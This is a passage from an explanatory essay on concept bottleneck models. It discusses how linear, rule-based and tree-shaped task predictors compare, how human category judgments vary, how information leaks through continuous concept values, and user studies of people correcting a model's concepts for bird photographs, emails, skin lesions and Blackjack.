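The third possibility is that the information gets through another way. A concept value that can be anything between 0 and 1 makes leakage possible. To make up for concepts missing from the list, some designers also add a side channel, a set of unnamed units that connect the image directly to the answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains how a linear model can use such units even when the list is complete. In the bird example, one unit could respond to black birds without yellow bills and another to yellow-billed birds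 that are not black. The final layer then only has to check whether either unit is active. Plumage and bill contain all the information the model needs, but the answer comes from the unnamed units, so a volunteer who corrects the bill colour may find that the answer doesn't change.

### Adding more concepts

Combinations of concepts may matter less when there are many concepts, which would strengthen the case for linear models. Battleday and colleagues' simulation supports this, since their prototype model caught up with the exemplar model as dimensions increased. Van Rensbergen, Ameel and colleagues, in *Using Support Vector Machines to Determine Linear Separability*, tested the idea on everyday categories with a linear support vector machine, which looks for the weighted sum of features that best separates two groups. Even with 30 to 51 features per pair of categories, it could not fully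 separate any of the pairs of man-made objects, and it separated only some of the natural ones.

A second test used 764 features for 129 animals and 1,295 features for 166 man-made objects. This time the program could separate all the animal categories except fish and mammals, and most of the object categories. Part of this improvement may come from the number of features alone, because when there are more features than items, a weighted sum can usually reproduce even an arbitrary division of the items.

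The same problem can make the concept names irrelevant. Many recent models get their concept values from a network trained on images and text, and each value is a weighted sum of that network's features. A linear task predictor then takes a weighted sum of these values, which is itself a weighted sum of the original features. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that replacing relevant concepts with random strings hardly changed the accuracy of such models. The bird model of Koh and colleagues avoids this particular problem because its concept predictor is not linear. Still, high accuracy with a long list of concepts doesn't show that a model uses the concepts as people understand them.

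A long list is also hard to follow. The volunteer can read the 22,400 weights of the bird model but can't keep them in mind, so knowing that each attribute has a fixed effect is of limited use. Bogani and colleagues gave participants only six concepts per task to reduce mental effort, citing evidence that people may find long lists impractical. With six concepts, though, designers can't assume separability and have to consider combinations again. Adding concepts can therefore restore a linear model's accuracy, but it also reduces the simplicity that made the model attractive.

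### Rules, trees and several sums

Designers can instead replace the weighted sum with a multi-layer task predictor, as in the knee model. This predictor can represent combinations of concepts, but a radiologist has little idea how it weighs them. Koh and colleagues also tried a weighted sum on the same task. It was about as accurate as the multi-layer predictor but improved less when they corrected the concepts, and they could not explain why.

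In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), Debot and colleagues designed a task predictor that people can read. The model learns a set of logic rules, selects one for each input, and applies it to the predicted concepts. For the imaginary birds, it could learn "the first species if black with a yellow bill" and "the first species if brown with a dark bill". With enough rules, it can represent any yes-or-no decision. People can read all the rules in advance, and software can check whether they guarantee a property, such as never identifying an all-brown bird as a crow.

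To predict the model's answer, the volunteer has to know both the rules and which one the model will select. In a 2025 successor, *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, a neural network selects the rule using the concept values and an internal description of the input whose features have no names. Correcting a concept may therefore change which rule is selected as well as the result of applying it. If two rules give opposite answers for the same bird, the network's selection in effect determines the species, and it may depend on information that no concept captures.

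De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, let the task predictor use several formulas, which are weighted sums in one version and expressions built from mathematical operations the user allows in another. Two very short formulas would be enough for A and B. An item with the first feature is in A unless it also has the third, and an item without the first feature is in A unless it has the second. A person can follow this more easily than a sum with extra concepts, but each added formula makes the model harder to follow. De Santis and colleagues accordingly present the number and form of the formulas as a way to trade accuracy against interpretability.

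The two-step rule is also a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) applies such trees to the bird photographs. A tree that used only yes-or-no concept values and asked at most eight questions per bird was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model whose task predictor had 60,000 adjustable numbers. The volunteer could check the answers one by one and see where correcting one would lead.

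But the tree provided explanations for only 57 percent of the data. It passed the other birds to an ordinary network that goes straight from the image to the species, so the volunteer has no concepts to check or correct for those birds. Many of the students who learned the non-separable shapes seem to have used a similar split, with a simple rule for most items and separate memories for the exceptions. But a person can usually point to the remembered exception, while the volunteer can't get one from the network.

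## Whether a concept unit means what its label says

Weighted sums, rules and trees all take the concept values as given. A tree that splits on whether a bird has a striped chest helps the volunteer only if "striped chest" means the same in the model as it does to the volunteer. People don't fully agree on what such labels mean, so it isn't always clear which meaning the model should match.

### Where people draw the line

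In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people changed their minds mostly about borderline items. Their 30 students judged 540 pairs of words. In both sessions, the students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they wavered on items such as bookends.

In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) tested whether people waver because nobody has told them what the categories are for, and found that stating a purpose generally made people neither more consistent nor more likely to agree. A purpose could have mattered, since a television might count as furniture to someone choosing how a living room should look, but not to someone working out how many sockets it needs. In the study, 60 students sorted eight lists of 24 words, then did the task again three to four weeks later. Some had a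 stated purpose, such as tax rules or a department store's stock database, and others had none. Tools were an exception to the general result, with 17 percent disagreement in the department-store version and 21 percent without a purpose, perhaps because people could picture where the store would keep each item.

For the most doubtful items, about 35 percent of answers went against the majority, yet people repeated their earlier answer about 82 percent of the time. If everyone had answered at random in those proportions, they would have repeated it only about 55 percent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). So people seem to differ in fairly stable ways, and the label on a doubtful case depends partly on who supplied it.

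Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found an even larger gap. They asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer 88 percent of the time when asked a question again, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time. People guessed that about two thirds of the others would agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

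A second experiment used yes-or-no questions about features, which are closer to concept labels. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. "Striped" is probably more like "feathered" than "graceful", though people could still disagree about whether a chest with a few faint streaks is striped. The person who labelled the training photographs and the volunteer who checks the output may therefore apply the label differently without knowing it.

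### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) explains how a single scale of similarity can produce both yes-or-no answers and degrees of typicality. As an item becomes more similar to a category's prototype, the chance that a person says it belongs to the category rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at 1. Typicality keeps rising after that, which explains why people judge both robins and penguins to be birds but find robins more typical. The curve fits McCloskey and Glucksberg's data well, across 482 items in 17 categories.

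Applying the same model to stripes shows what information is lost in a label. Suppose that people's thresholds for calling a chest striped follow a bell curve. Then 69 percent of people would call a chest striped if it is half a standard deviation above the average threshold, 98 percent if it is two above, and 99.9 percent if it is three above. All three chests get the label 1. A chest half a standard deviation below the average gets the label 0, although 31 percent of people would call it striped and it looks more like the first chest than the third does.

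Adding "unclear" as a third label wouldn't solve the problem, because it would replace one blurred boundary with two. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were no more consistent when picking out the clear members of a category than when simply deciding what belongs. Recording the share of people who said yes would keep more information, but it requires several people to label every photograph.

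### How a concept value can carry the answer

Most concept predictors give a value between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no. Suppose that two species of sparrow both have striped chests, so the correct label is 1 for every photograph of either. The label can't help to tell the species apart. But suppose the concept predictor gives 0.62 to photographs of species A and 0.71 to photographs of species B, and the task predictor computes:

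score = 100 × (value for striped chest) − 66.5

The model predicts species A when the score is negative and species B when it is positive. Species A gets −4.5 and species B gets 4.5, so the model is always right. The volunteer sees "striped chest: yes" for both species and can't tell from the display why the predictions differ. This is leakage, because the value carries information beyond what the concept's name describes and the task predictor uses that information.

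Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to make the model's answer wrong. Suppose the volunteer looks at a bird of species A, agrees that its chest is striped, and changes 0.62 to 1. The score rises to 33.5 and the model wrongly switches to species B. If the volunteer enters 0 instead, the score is −66.5 and the model keeps the right species, but on the false basis that the chest isn't striped.

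Joint training can produce values like these, but independent training gives the task predictor only 0s and 1s, so the predictor can't learn to use the difference between 0.62 and 0.71.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when a concept value gives more information about the answer than the correct label does. If the two sparrows are equally common, the label gives no information about the species, while the value gives one bit, which is enough to tell which of the two it is. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the value for one concept gives more information about another concept than the correct label does, for example when the value for "striped chest" also indicates the colour of the bill.

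This definition compares the value with the label, not with what the words mean. If species A has fainter stripes, then 0.62 and 0.71 may be reasonable estimates of how striped each chest is. They would still count as leakage, because the yes-or-no label doesn't record that difference. A high leakage score may therefore partly reflect crude labels. The volunteer would have trouble with the correction whatever the reason for the lower value, since confirming the stripes changes the predicted species.

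Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes the leak in this example, but it doesn't rule out leakage. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. Training the units to match concept labels discourages such codes, but a pattern of mistakes could still carry some information about the species.

### Looking for leakage inside the model

Espinosa Zarlenga traces the concern to two demonstrations from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect an output, to show that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on the relevant part of the bird. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a task predictor can get information about other concepts or the answer from continuous concept values.

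In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examine how a network organizes its evidence for each concept. In one example, they covered the parts of a bird photograph relevant to several concepts. The classifier's scores for some of those concepts rose instead of falling, and two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong. It still named the species correctly, so it may have recognized the bird from other evidence.

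Huang and colleagues studied the network's filters, internal units that respond to visual patterns. They sorted the filters into 16 groups, putting filters that tend to respond together in the same group, and calculated two scores. Coherence is high when the filters in a group mostly track the same concept. Coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that belong to its main group. The integrity score is the square root of their product, so a model scores well only if both are high.

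The study compared a standard concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. It also included a third model, trained with an extra term that rewards similar responses within a group and different responses between groups. The table gives the results for birds.

| Model | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity score | Correct concepts | Correct species | Correct species, background masked |
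|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8% | 65.3% | 36.0% |
| Concept embedding | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5% | 68.8% | 35.4% |
| Trained for integrity | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6% | 68.7% | 40.2% |

The concept embedding model was the most accurate, but it spread its evidence for each concept across many groups. Accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't show how the network predicts them.

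Masking the background lowered concept accuracy by about 5 percentage points in each model, but species accuracy fell by 28 to 34 points. The concept values may have been carrying information from the background. The concept errors alone might also explain the fall, since a 5-point drop across 112 attributes means nearly six more mistakes per bird. The model trained for integrity lost the least accuracy, both in this test and on sets of animal and face photographs.

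Huang and colleagues also replaced the predicted concepts with correct values and, in a separate test, with incorrect ones. If a model's answers depend on the named concepts, correct values should improve the answers and incorrect values should worsen them. The concept embedding model improved less with correct values than the other two models did, and it worsened less with incorrect values than the model trained for integrity did. This suggests it relied more on information outside the named concepts.

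However, the integrity score doesn't predict these effects very well. The standard model gained at least as much from correct values as the model trained for integrity, although its integrity score was lower on all three sets of photographs. Each result comes from a single training run, and the score depends on the number of groups, falling from 0.693 with eight groups to 0.383 with 64. Huang and colleagues don't regard their intervention test as a direct measurement of leakage. They also warn that a tidy group of filters may track a shortcut that happens to occur with the concept.

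### Penalizing extra information

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage during training by limiting how much the concept values reveal about the photograph. If X is the photograph, Z the network's internal description of it, C the concept values and Y the answer, training tries to increase:

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms keep the concepts connected to the network's description and useful for the answer. The last term penalizes them for carrying other details of the photograph.

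On the bird photographs, the better of the two versions of this penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model from 70.8 to 72.7 percent. An independently trained model with yes-or-no concepts improved from 64.4 to 69.1 percent. An ordinary network reached 91.9 percent. Results on the animal photographs were mixed, and some models became slightly less accurate. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage and more predictable effects from corrections.

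But the formula doesn't discourage every kind of leakage. Any information about the species in the concept values comes from the photograph, so it counts once in the second term and again, multiplied by β, in the penalty. When β is below 1, the second term outweighs the penalty, so the formula still favours keeping the difference between 0.62 and 0.71. It mainly discourages details that don't help predict the species, such as the weather. Training still has to rely on the concept labels to keep information about the species out of "striped chest".

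### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers shouldn't try to remove all leakage, because real lists of concepts usually leave out something the task needs. For example, a model that must recognize reptiles will make avoidable mistakes if its concepts leave out scales, unless it gets the missing information from the image in some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if the extra information fills the gap and stays separate from the part of the model that a person changes when making a correction.

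Leaky models, whose concept units carry information beyond their labels, don't always improve when their concepts are corrected. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained several of them with only 22 bird concepts, some hardly improved after receiving the correct values. The remedy was an added training term that measures the error on the answer after every concept has been set to its correct label. This rewards the model for using corrections and for keeping the extra information where corrections don't erase it.

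In one test, a model with the 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, trained with the extra term, identified 73.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model with only the concepts. The larger model predicted the concepts about as well and benefited more from corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, close to the 4.5 shared by two separately trained copies of the concept-only model. When the larger model was trained without the extra term, it shared only 2.0 with the concept-only model.

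These results show that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections, and that a model without it may be too inaccurate to use. They give less reason to think that the volunteer can anticipate an answer or notice what is wrong with it. The gain of nearly 26 percentage points must come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't show. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute, since many small weights can add up to a large effect.

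Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts prevents any model, leaky or not, from fully explaining its predictions. But this seems to confuse explaining a prediction with getting it right. A model without leakage may get the species wrong because concepts are missing, but its answer still follows from the values on the screen, so the volunteer can trace the error to a wrong value or a missing concept. If the model also uses 500 unnamed units, the volunteer may have no idea why the species is wrong, even when every displayed concept is correct.

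Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections much less reliable when new photographs differ from the training set, and doesn't dispute that models may learn misleading shortcuts. A bird survey that moves to a new region or season could have both problems. If a survey needs the extra accuracy, separate unnamed units are probably better than information hidden in a unit called "striped chest", because the program can at least show how much they contributed to the score.

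### Labels that describe the species

The way training images are labeled can make a concept unit mean something other than its name. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a sparrow photographed from behind is still labeled "striped chest" if most birds of its species have one. Because the chest isn't visible, the concept predictor can get the label right only by using something else in the photograph, such as the pattern on the back. Training therefore rewards the unit for recognizing species with striped chests, even in photographs that don't show the stripes.

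High concept accuracy is then ambiguous, because the test labels follow the same rule. A model that correctly marks stripes as not visible scores lower than one that identifies the species and predicts the concepts from it. The covered photographs in Huang and colleagues' example show what this may look like in practice.

The volunteer will probably judge the photograph, so if no chest is visible, they might understandably change "striped chest" to 0. The task predictor will treat that as evidence against every species with a striped chest, including the correct one. Adding a "can't see" option wouldn't be enough, because the model's training never distinguished a hidden chest from a plain one. Somebody would have to relabel the photographs individually.

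Clearer names can't fix this either. Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts in their bird and email data to make them less ambiguous to study participants. That helps people read the display, but a classifier still learns from labels assigned under the old names.

### Concepts that machines find and name

Labelling thousands of photographs is expensive, so many newer models don't use human labels for concepts. Some use CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to score how well each word in a list fits a photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this works only if words can describe the useful concepts and the network has learned about the subject. Concepts such as "red" are likely to cause fewer problems than the details that distinguish two skin lesions.

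*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. The method leaves one network unchanged and trains a second, a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. It also trains an ordinary classifier, called the teacher. The bottleneck then grows one pattern at a time. In each round, the program looks at the cases where the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, finds parts of the input that the teacher uses but the bottleneck ignores, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference.

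A final round of training lets the classifier work with only the first few concepts on the list. It can stop early when its confidence is high and use more concepts for harder cases. Stammer and colleagues report accuracy close to the teacher's with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no human labels use.

A shorter list makes it practical to check the names. A quick way to name a pattern is to choose the word with the highest CLIP similarity to it, but this can miss where the concept stops applying. If a pattern responds to red apples, the right name might be "red", "round" or "fruit", much as Quine's linguist could not tell what "gavagai" meant. Stammer and colleagues suggest testing such names with an AI agent that creates or edits images, for example by changing the colour while keeping the shape. They still want a person to review the few dozen names, partly because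 a correctly named concept may be a bad reason for the model's answer.

Machine-found concepts also make leakage harder to measure, because the mutual-information definition compares a concept's value with its correct label, and these concepts don't have one until somebody provides it. The final classifier in AnyBottle uses the strength of each pattern, not just whether it is present, so small differences in strength could affect the answer, as the difference between 0.62 and 0.71 did for the sparrows.

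### Bottlenecks for text

The same approach works on text. Stammer and colleagues applied AnyBottle to news articles and medical abstracts by replacing the image network and its patterns with ones for text, so the network describes words or parts of words instead of image patches. They also describe two earlier methods for text. In Ludan and colleagues' method, a language model looks at examples the classifier got wrong and proposes new concepts. Bhan and colleagues use a program that ranks candidate concepts by importance and adds them until an extra, unnamed channel stops helping.

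AnyBottle scores each concept by its highest value anywhere in the text, so a program could show which word produced that value. This would help someone check a concept such as "time pressure" in Bogani and colleagues' email classifier. If the value peaks at "within 24 hours", the name looks reasonable, but if it peaks at the name of a bank, the name probably doesn't fit. The check isn't conclusive, because a language model's representation of a word also depends on the words around it.

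People may find it harder to agree on concepts in text than on visible features. Bogani and colleagues chose the emails partly because judging whether one contains a concept such as time pressure is somewhat subjective. A language model can apply the same standard to thousands of emails, but the person reading the display may use a different one. If Marti and colleagues' results apply here, that person will also overestimate how many others share their standard.

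### Attaching pictures to concepts

Examples might show the volunteer what the model counts as a striped chest, which a name alone can't do. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) put a set of reference pictures between the photograph and the concepts. They call these pictures prototypes, in the same sense as in prototype networks.

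The model uses a segmentation network to cut the photograph into parts, such as a head or a wing. It then compares each part with the prototypes and assigns it the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. A table shows each prototype as a picture beside its concepts, so a person can check whether the picture matches the listed concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" in this model means "looks like either of those two pictures".

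Colamonaco and colleagues took several steps to make the table trustworthy. The model passes only yes-or-no concepts to the task predictor, so it can't leak extra information through differences like that between 0.62 and 0.71. It also recomputes its internal description of each prototype from the picture in the table, so the description contains nothing that isn't in the picture. Halfway through training, the program replaces every prototype with the most similar real image part, so the volunteer doesn't have to interpret a blurry, made-up image. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other leading concept bottleneck models.

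The table could expose the problem with species labels. If the model had learned to infer a striped chest from the bird's back, the volunteer might see a picture of a back with "striped chest" beside it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model would show only the concept's name and a value.

The volunteer could then change the labels of that prototype, delete it or add a better one. This affects every later photograph that resembles the prototype, so one correction can fix many errors, but a mistaken correction can also cause many. Correcting a concept in a single photograph may change other concepts in it, because the model can exclude all the prototypes that disagree with the correction. This is useful if the model had matched the wrong part, but the volunteer may not expect a correction to the chest to change the wings.

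Even with the pictures, the volunteer can't see how the network measures whether one image part "looks like" another. Two parts may be close in its feature space because of their texture or lighting, as with the lizards that one network placed near plants. A prototype with clear stripes and the right labels is therefore only partial evidence that the model uses the concept correctly. To test this further, the volunteer needs to see which new photographs the model matches to that picture, especially those with stripes so faint that people would disagree about them.

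## What happens when people correct a concept bottleneck

Most tests of whether people can correct a concept bottleneck model use a program instead of people. The program replaces the model's concept predictions with the dataset's labels, as in the simulation by Koh and colleagues. Galliamov and colleagues describe a typical version, in which the program picks groups of related concepts at random and records the model's accuracy as it replaces more of them. Accuracy usually rises, and researchers often treat this as evidence that people could improve the model in the same way.

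Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use a variant of this test in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. In their system, one network describes a photograph in words and a second names the category from the description alone. For what they call "human intervention", a program added to each description the phrase most strongly associated with the correct category. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 55.5 percent on the 20 bird species that the system most often got wrong. But the program needed the correct species to choose the phrase, and a volunteer who knew the species would not need to edit the description.

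Even true concept labels don't always help. Koh and colleagues found that one jointly trained model, which gave little weight to concept accuracy during training, did slightly worse when given the true labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using the true labels raised accuracy on birds from 76.5 to 83.2 percent, correcting about 830 wrong answers but making about 440 right answers wrong.

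*TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. The model's accuracy fell below its starting level when a program corrected more than two randomly chosen concepts. Some concepts were measurements, and others were percentage changes or warning flags that depended on those measurements, so correcting only some left the values inconsistent. A doctor who corrects a measurement without updating the values that depend on it could make the model's answer worse in the same way.

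### What the program assumes about people

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) objects that these tests assume people know when to intervene and are always right when they do. Some researchers acknowledge this limitation in their own tests. For example, the cancer imaging paper *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) calls its correction test an "oracle analysis" because the program already had information on which concepts were wrong.

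Corrections can do harm even when the person making them is fairly accurate. Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model got about four of the 112 attributes wrong on each photograph. Someone who changes every value they disagree with ends up with a list of their own judgments. If they are right 95 percent of the time, that list will contain between five and six mistakes on average, more than the model made.

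In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when ordinary people supply the labels. They asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each and to say how likely each colour, shape or pattern was. People tended to overestimate the probability of features that seemed likely and underestimate the probability of less likely ones. When the researchers fed these judgments to a model, some corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct one wrong. The participants only labelled photographs, so the study doesn't show which of the model's values they would have chosen to change.

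### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues had people make the corrections themselves. They recruited 705 people online in the UK for two studies. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was correct on eight of the ten.

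The researchers divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw six concepts, in blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if it hadn't. The fourth could click on a box to change it and see whether the model's answer changed.

The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were more subjective than bird concepts such as "white throat" and "striped chest". The researchers used only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were visible. When two of the researchers labelled the items separately, they agreed on 74 percent of the email concepts and 90 percent of the bird concepts.

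| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three groups that received help did better than the group without help, and they did not reliably differ from each other. For birds, only the groups that saw concepts did reliably better than the group without help, but they did not do reliably better than the group that saw only the answer. The overall results therefore don't establish that the concepts themselves helped.

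People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the email study, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones. In the bird study, they changed 33 percent and 5 percent. Even so, they left at least two thirds of the model's mistakes uncorrected, while the simulated tests assume that people correct every mistake in the concepts they check.

On emails, people were right 82 percent of the time when they changed a concept and 83 percent when they didn't. On birds, they were right 88 percent of the time when they changed a concept and 79 percent when they didn't. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants and between photographs, but people may have changed concepts more often on the birds they examined more carefully, which could explain some of the higher accuracy.

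About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (36 percent for emails and 35 percent for birds). Leaving them out raised accuracy on birds to 86 percent, and the improvement over seeing only the model's answer was only just statistically reliable. The people who changed concepts may already have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation is the whole explanation, because leaving out people who never changed a concept in the email study made no comparable difference. Their point is reasonable, but motivation may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

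### Whether people caught the model's mistakes

A supervisor is most useful when the model is wrong. On the emails the model misclassified, people who saw only its answer were right 55 percent of the time, while those who also saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68 percent. The second group did about as well as people without help, so seeing the concepts seems to have kept them from being misled. People who could change the concepts scored between these two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

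The bird study gave no sign that the concepts made people better at catching the model's mistakes than they would have been alone. When the model was wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60 percent of the time, or 65 percent excluding those who never changed anything. Judging from the published averages, people without help got roughly 69 percent of the same birds right, though the differences between the groups on these birds were not reliable.

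The improvement on birds came from photographs that the model had identified correctly. On these, people were right 74 percent of the time without help, 85 percent with the model's answer, and about 90 percent when they also saw the concepts. The concepts seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept correct answers. This is useful, but the volunteer's job on the bird survey is to find the model's mistakes.

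Visible concept errors may also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could see but not change the concepts tended to follow the model's correct answers less often as concept errors increased. This didn't happen among people who could change the concepts. The effect was small, but it suggests that being able to correct a concept like "striped chest" may help people separate a mistake about the chest from a mistake about the species.

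Trust ratings did not differ overall between the groups in either study. However, people who did change concepts agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a human novice than people who saw only its answers. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 rather than 4 for emails, and 4 rather than 5 for birds. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since a model that is wrong on two items in ten deserves some suspicion.

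### Dermatologists and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology to look at ten images each and decide whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70 percent of the images. The participants could adjust each concept with a slider.

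Seven of the twelve used the sliders, making 93 changes on 32 of the 120 images they judged between them. About half of the changes looked like attempts to correct the model, and the others looked more like tests of how it would respond. Only 14 changes altered the model's answer.

When the experts changed nothing, they agreed with the model on 82 percent of the images, which was higher than the model's accuracy. When they changed something, they had agreed with its original answer only 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped the experts trust the model the right amount, and that the others trusted it too much. But the experts may have used the sliders because they already doubted the answer. A person can also agree with a model on 70 percent of the images and still trust it on the ones it gets wrong.

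People who used the sliders were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who didn't. Nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so we can't know from this study whether the model's help made any difference.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The model had two versions, one about 99 percent accurate and the other about 81 percent. Half the participants could change the concepts, but only 23 of these 52 did.

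When people changed a concept, their agreement with the model rose from 77 percent for its original suggestion to 83 percent for its final one. Their accuracy did not improve significantly. Among people who saw concepts without extra visual explanation, those who made changes did better than those who didn't with the less accurate model (84 against 76 percent), but slightly worse with the more accurate one (84 against 87 percent). Furby and colleagues warn that interacting with a model can lead people to trust it too much, especially when they are not experts.

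Simply showing the concepts did improve accuracy, from 85 to 91 percent with the better model and from 78 to 81 percent with the other. The improvement was barely significant, and each group had only 13 people. Bogani and colleagues also criticize using sliders for true-or-false concepts, since it isn't clear what 0.6 means when the question is whether the dealer's card is a ten.

People's changes in these two studies usually made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models relied on different concepts from the ones people considered important. The form of the task predictor may also have contributed. Their task predictors were small multi-layer networks, in which the effect of one concept can depend on the others, while Bogani and colleagues used a weighted sum.

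### How many concepts people will check

The main evidence on how many concepts people can handle comes from *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It concerns people's abilities, so progress in AI hasn't made it obsolete. In the study, 125 people looked at photographs of places such as kitchens and art galleries. Some marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present and then predicted which of four categories the model would choose. Others saw only example photographs from each category.

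| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 12 seconds |

Participants shown more concepts took longer to check them and recognized a smaller share. At the pace of the 32-concept group, a volunteer would need more than two and a half minutes to check the 112 bird attributes on one photograph. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts were preferred by 82 percent of participants, and those with 64 by 6 percent.

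This study also tested whether people could predict the model's answer. The concepts that people marked indicated the right category about 64 percent of the time, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 concepts. People who saw only the example photographs were right 60 percent of the time and spent much less time on each photograph. The advantage from concepts was small partly because people's mistakes in recognizing them often gave the wrong category the highest score.

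Newer work tries to ask people about only a few concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits how many concepts a person can correct and selects those most likely to change the answer. In *TRACE*, when the program corrected the most influential concepts first, about five of them produced most of the brain tumour model's improvement. A short list chosen this way may be nearly as useful as a complete one, although the program ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one had helped.

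Pugnana and colleagues instead train the model to pass a concept to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right. They simulated people who were right 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time. When the penalty for asking was very small, the model handed over every decision, so the designer has to set a penalty that realistically reflects the demand on people's time. Collins and colleagues point out that concepts that are difficult for the model may also be difficult for people, for example when a tail is hidden.

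### Why clear concepts may have helped more

Research on categorization offers a plausible reason why corrections worked better for birds than for emails. People often disagree about borderline cases, so someone who turns off "time pressure" may be replacing the model's standard with their own rather than fixing a mistake. People have less room to disagree about whether a bird's throat is white, which fits the fact that they changed a smaller share of the correct concepts for birds than for emails.

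But the two studies differed in several other ways. Most people have years of experience with emails and can compare a new one with many they remember. Few participants would have known the two sparrows, and the instructions showed only three photographs of each. Research on learning suggests that three photographs are too few to show which features vary within a species, so a list of useful features should help a great deal.

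Before they started, the groups that saw the concepts also received a list linking features to species, such as a striped chest to the Savannah sparrow. The other groups didn't get this list. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a short lesson in bird identification, which would have helped even without the model.

Corrections could also raise accuracy much less in the email study. On a larger set of test emails, the model was right 92.3 percent of the time using its own concept estimates and 93 percent using the dataset's labels. For the sparrows, the labels raised its accuracy from 81.4 to 100 percent. Even perfect corrections to the email concepts would hardly have improved the model's overall accuracy, however clear the concepts were. This alone might explain why changing them brought no gain.

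In the Blackjack study, most people who could change the concepts never did, and those who did were not significantly more accurate, even though anyone can check the total of a hand of cards. This is further evidence that clear concepts don't guarantee useful corrections, though the study's sliders and small groups make the result hard to compare with the bird study.

Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues asked people to predict what a correction would do, and this may be harder than it looks even with a weighted sum. In the email and bird models, each concept had a hidden value between −1 and 1, and a click moved it to the opposite extreme. The change in the score was therefore:

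change = weight × (1 + size of the hidden value)

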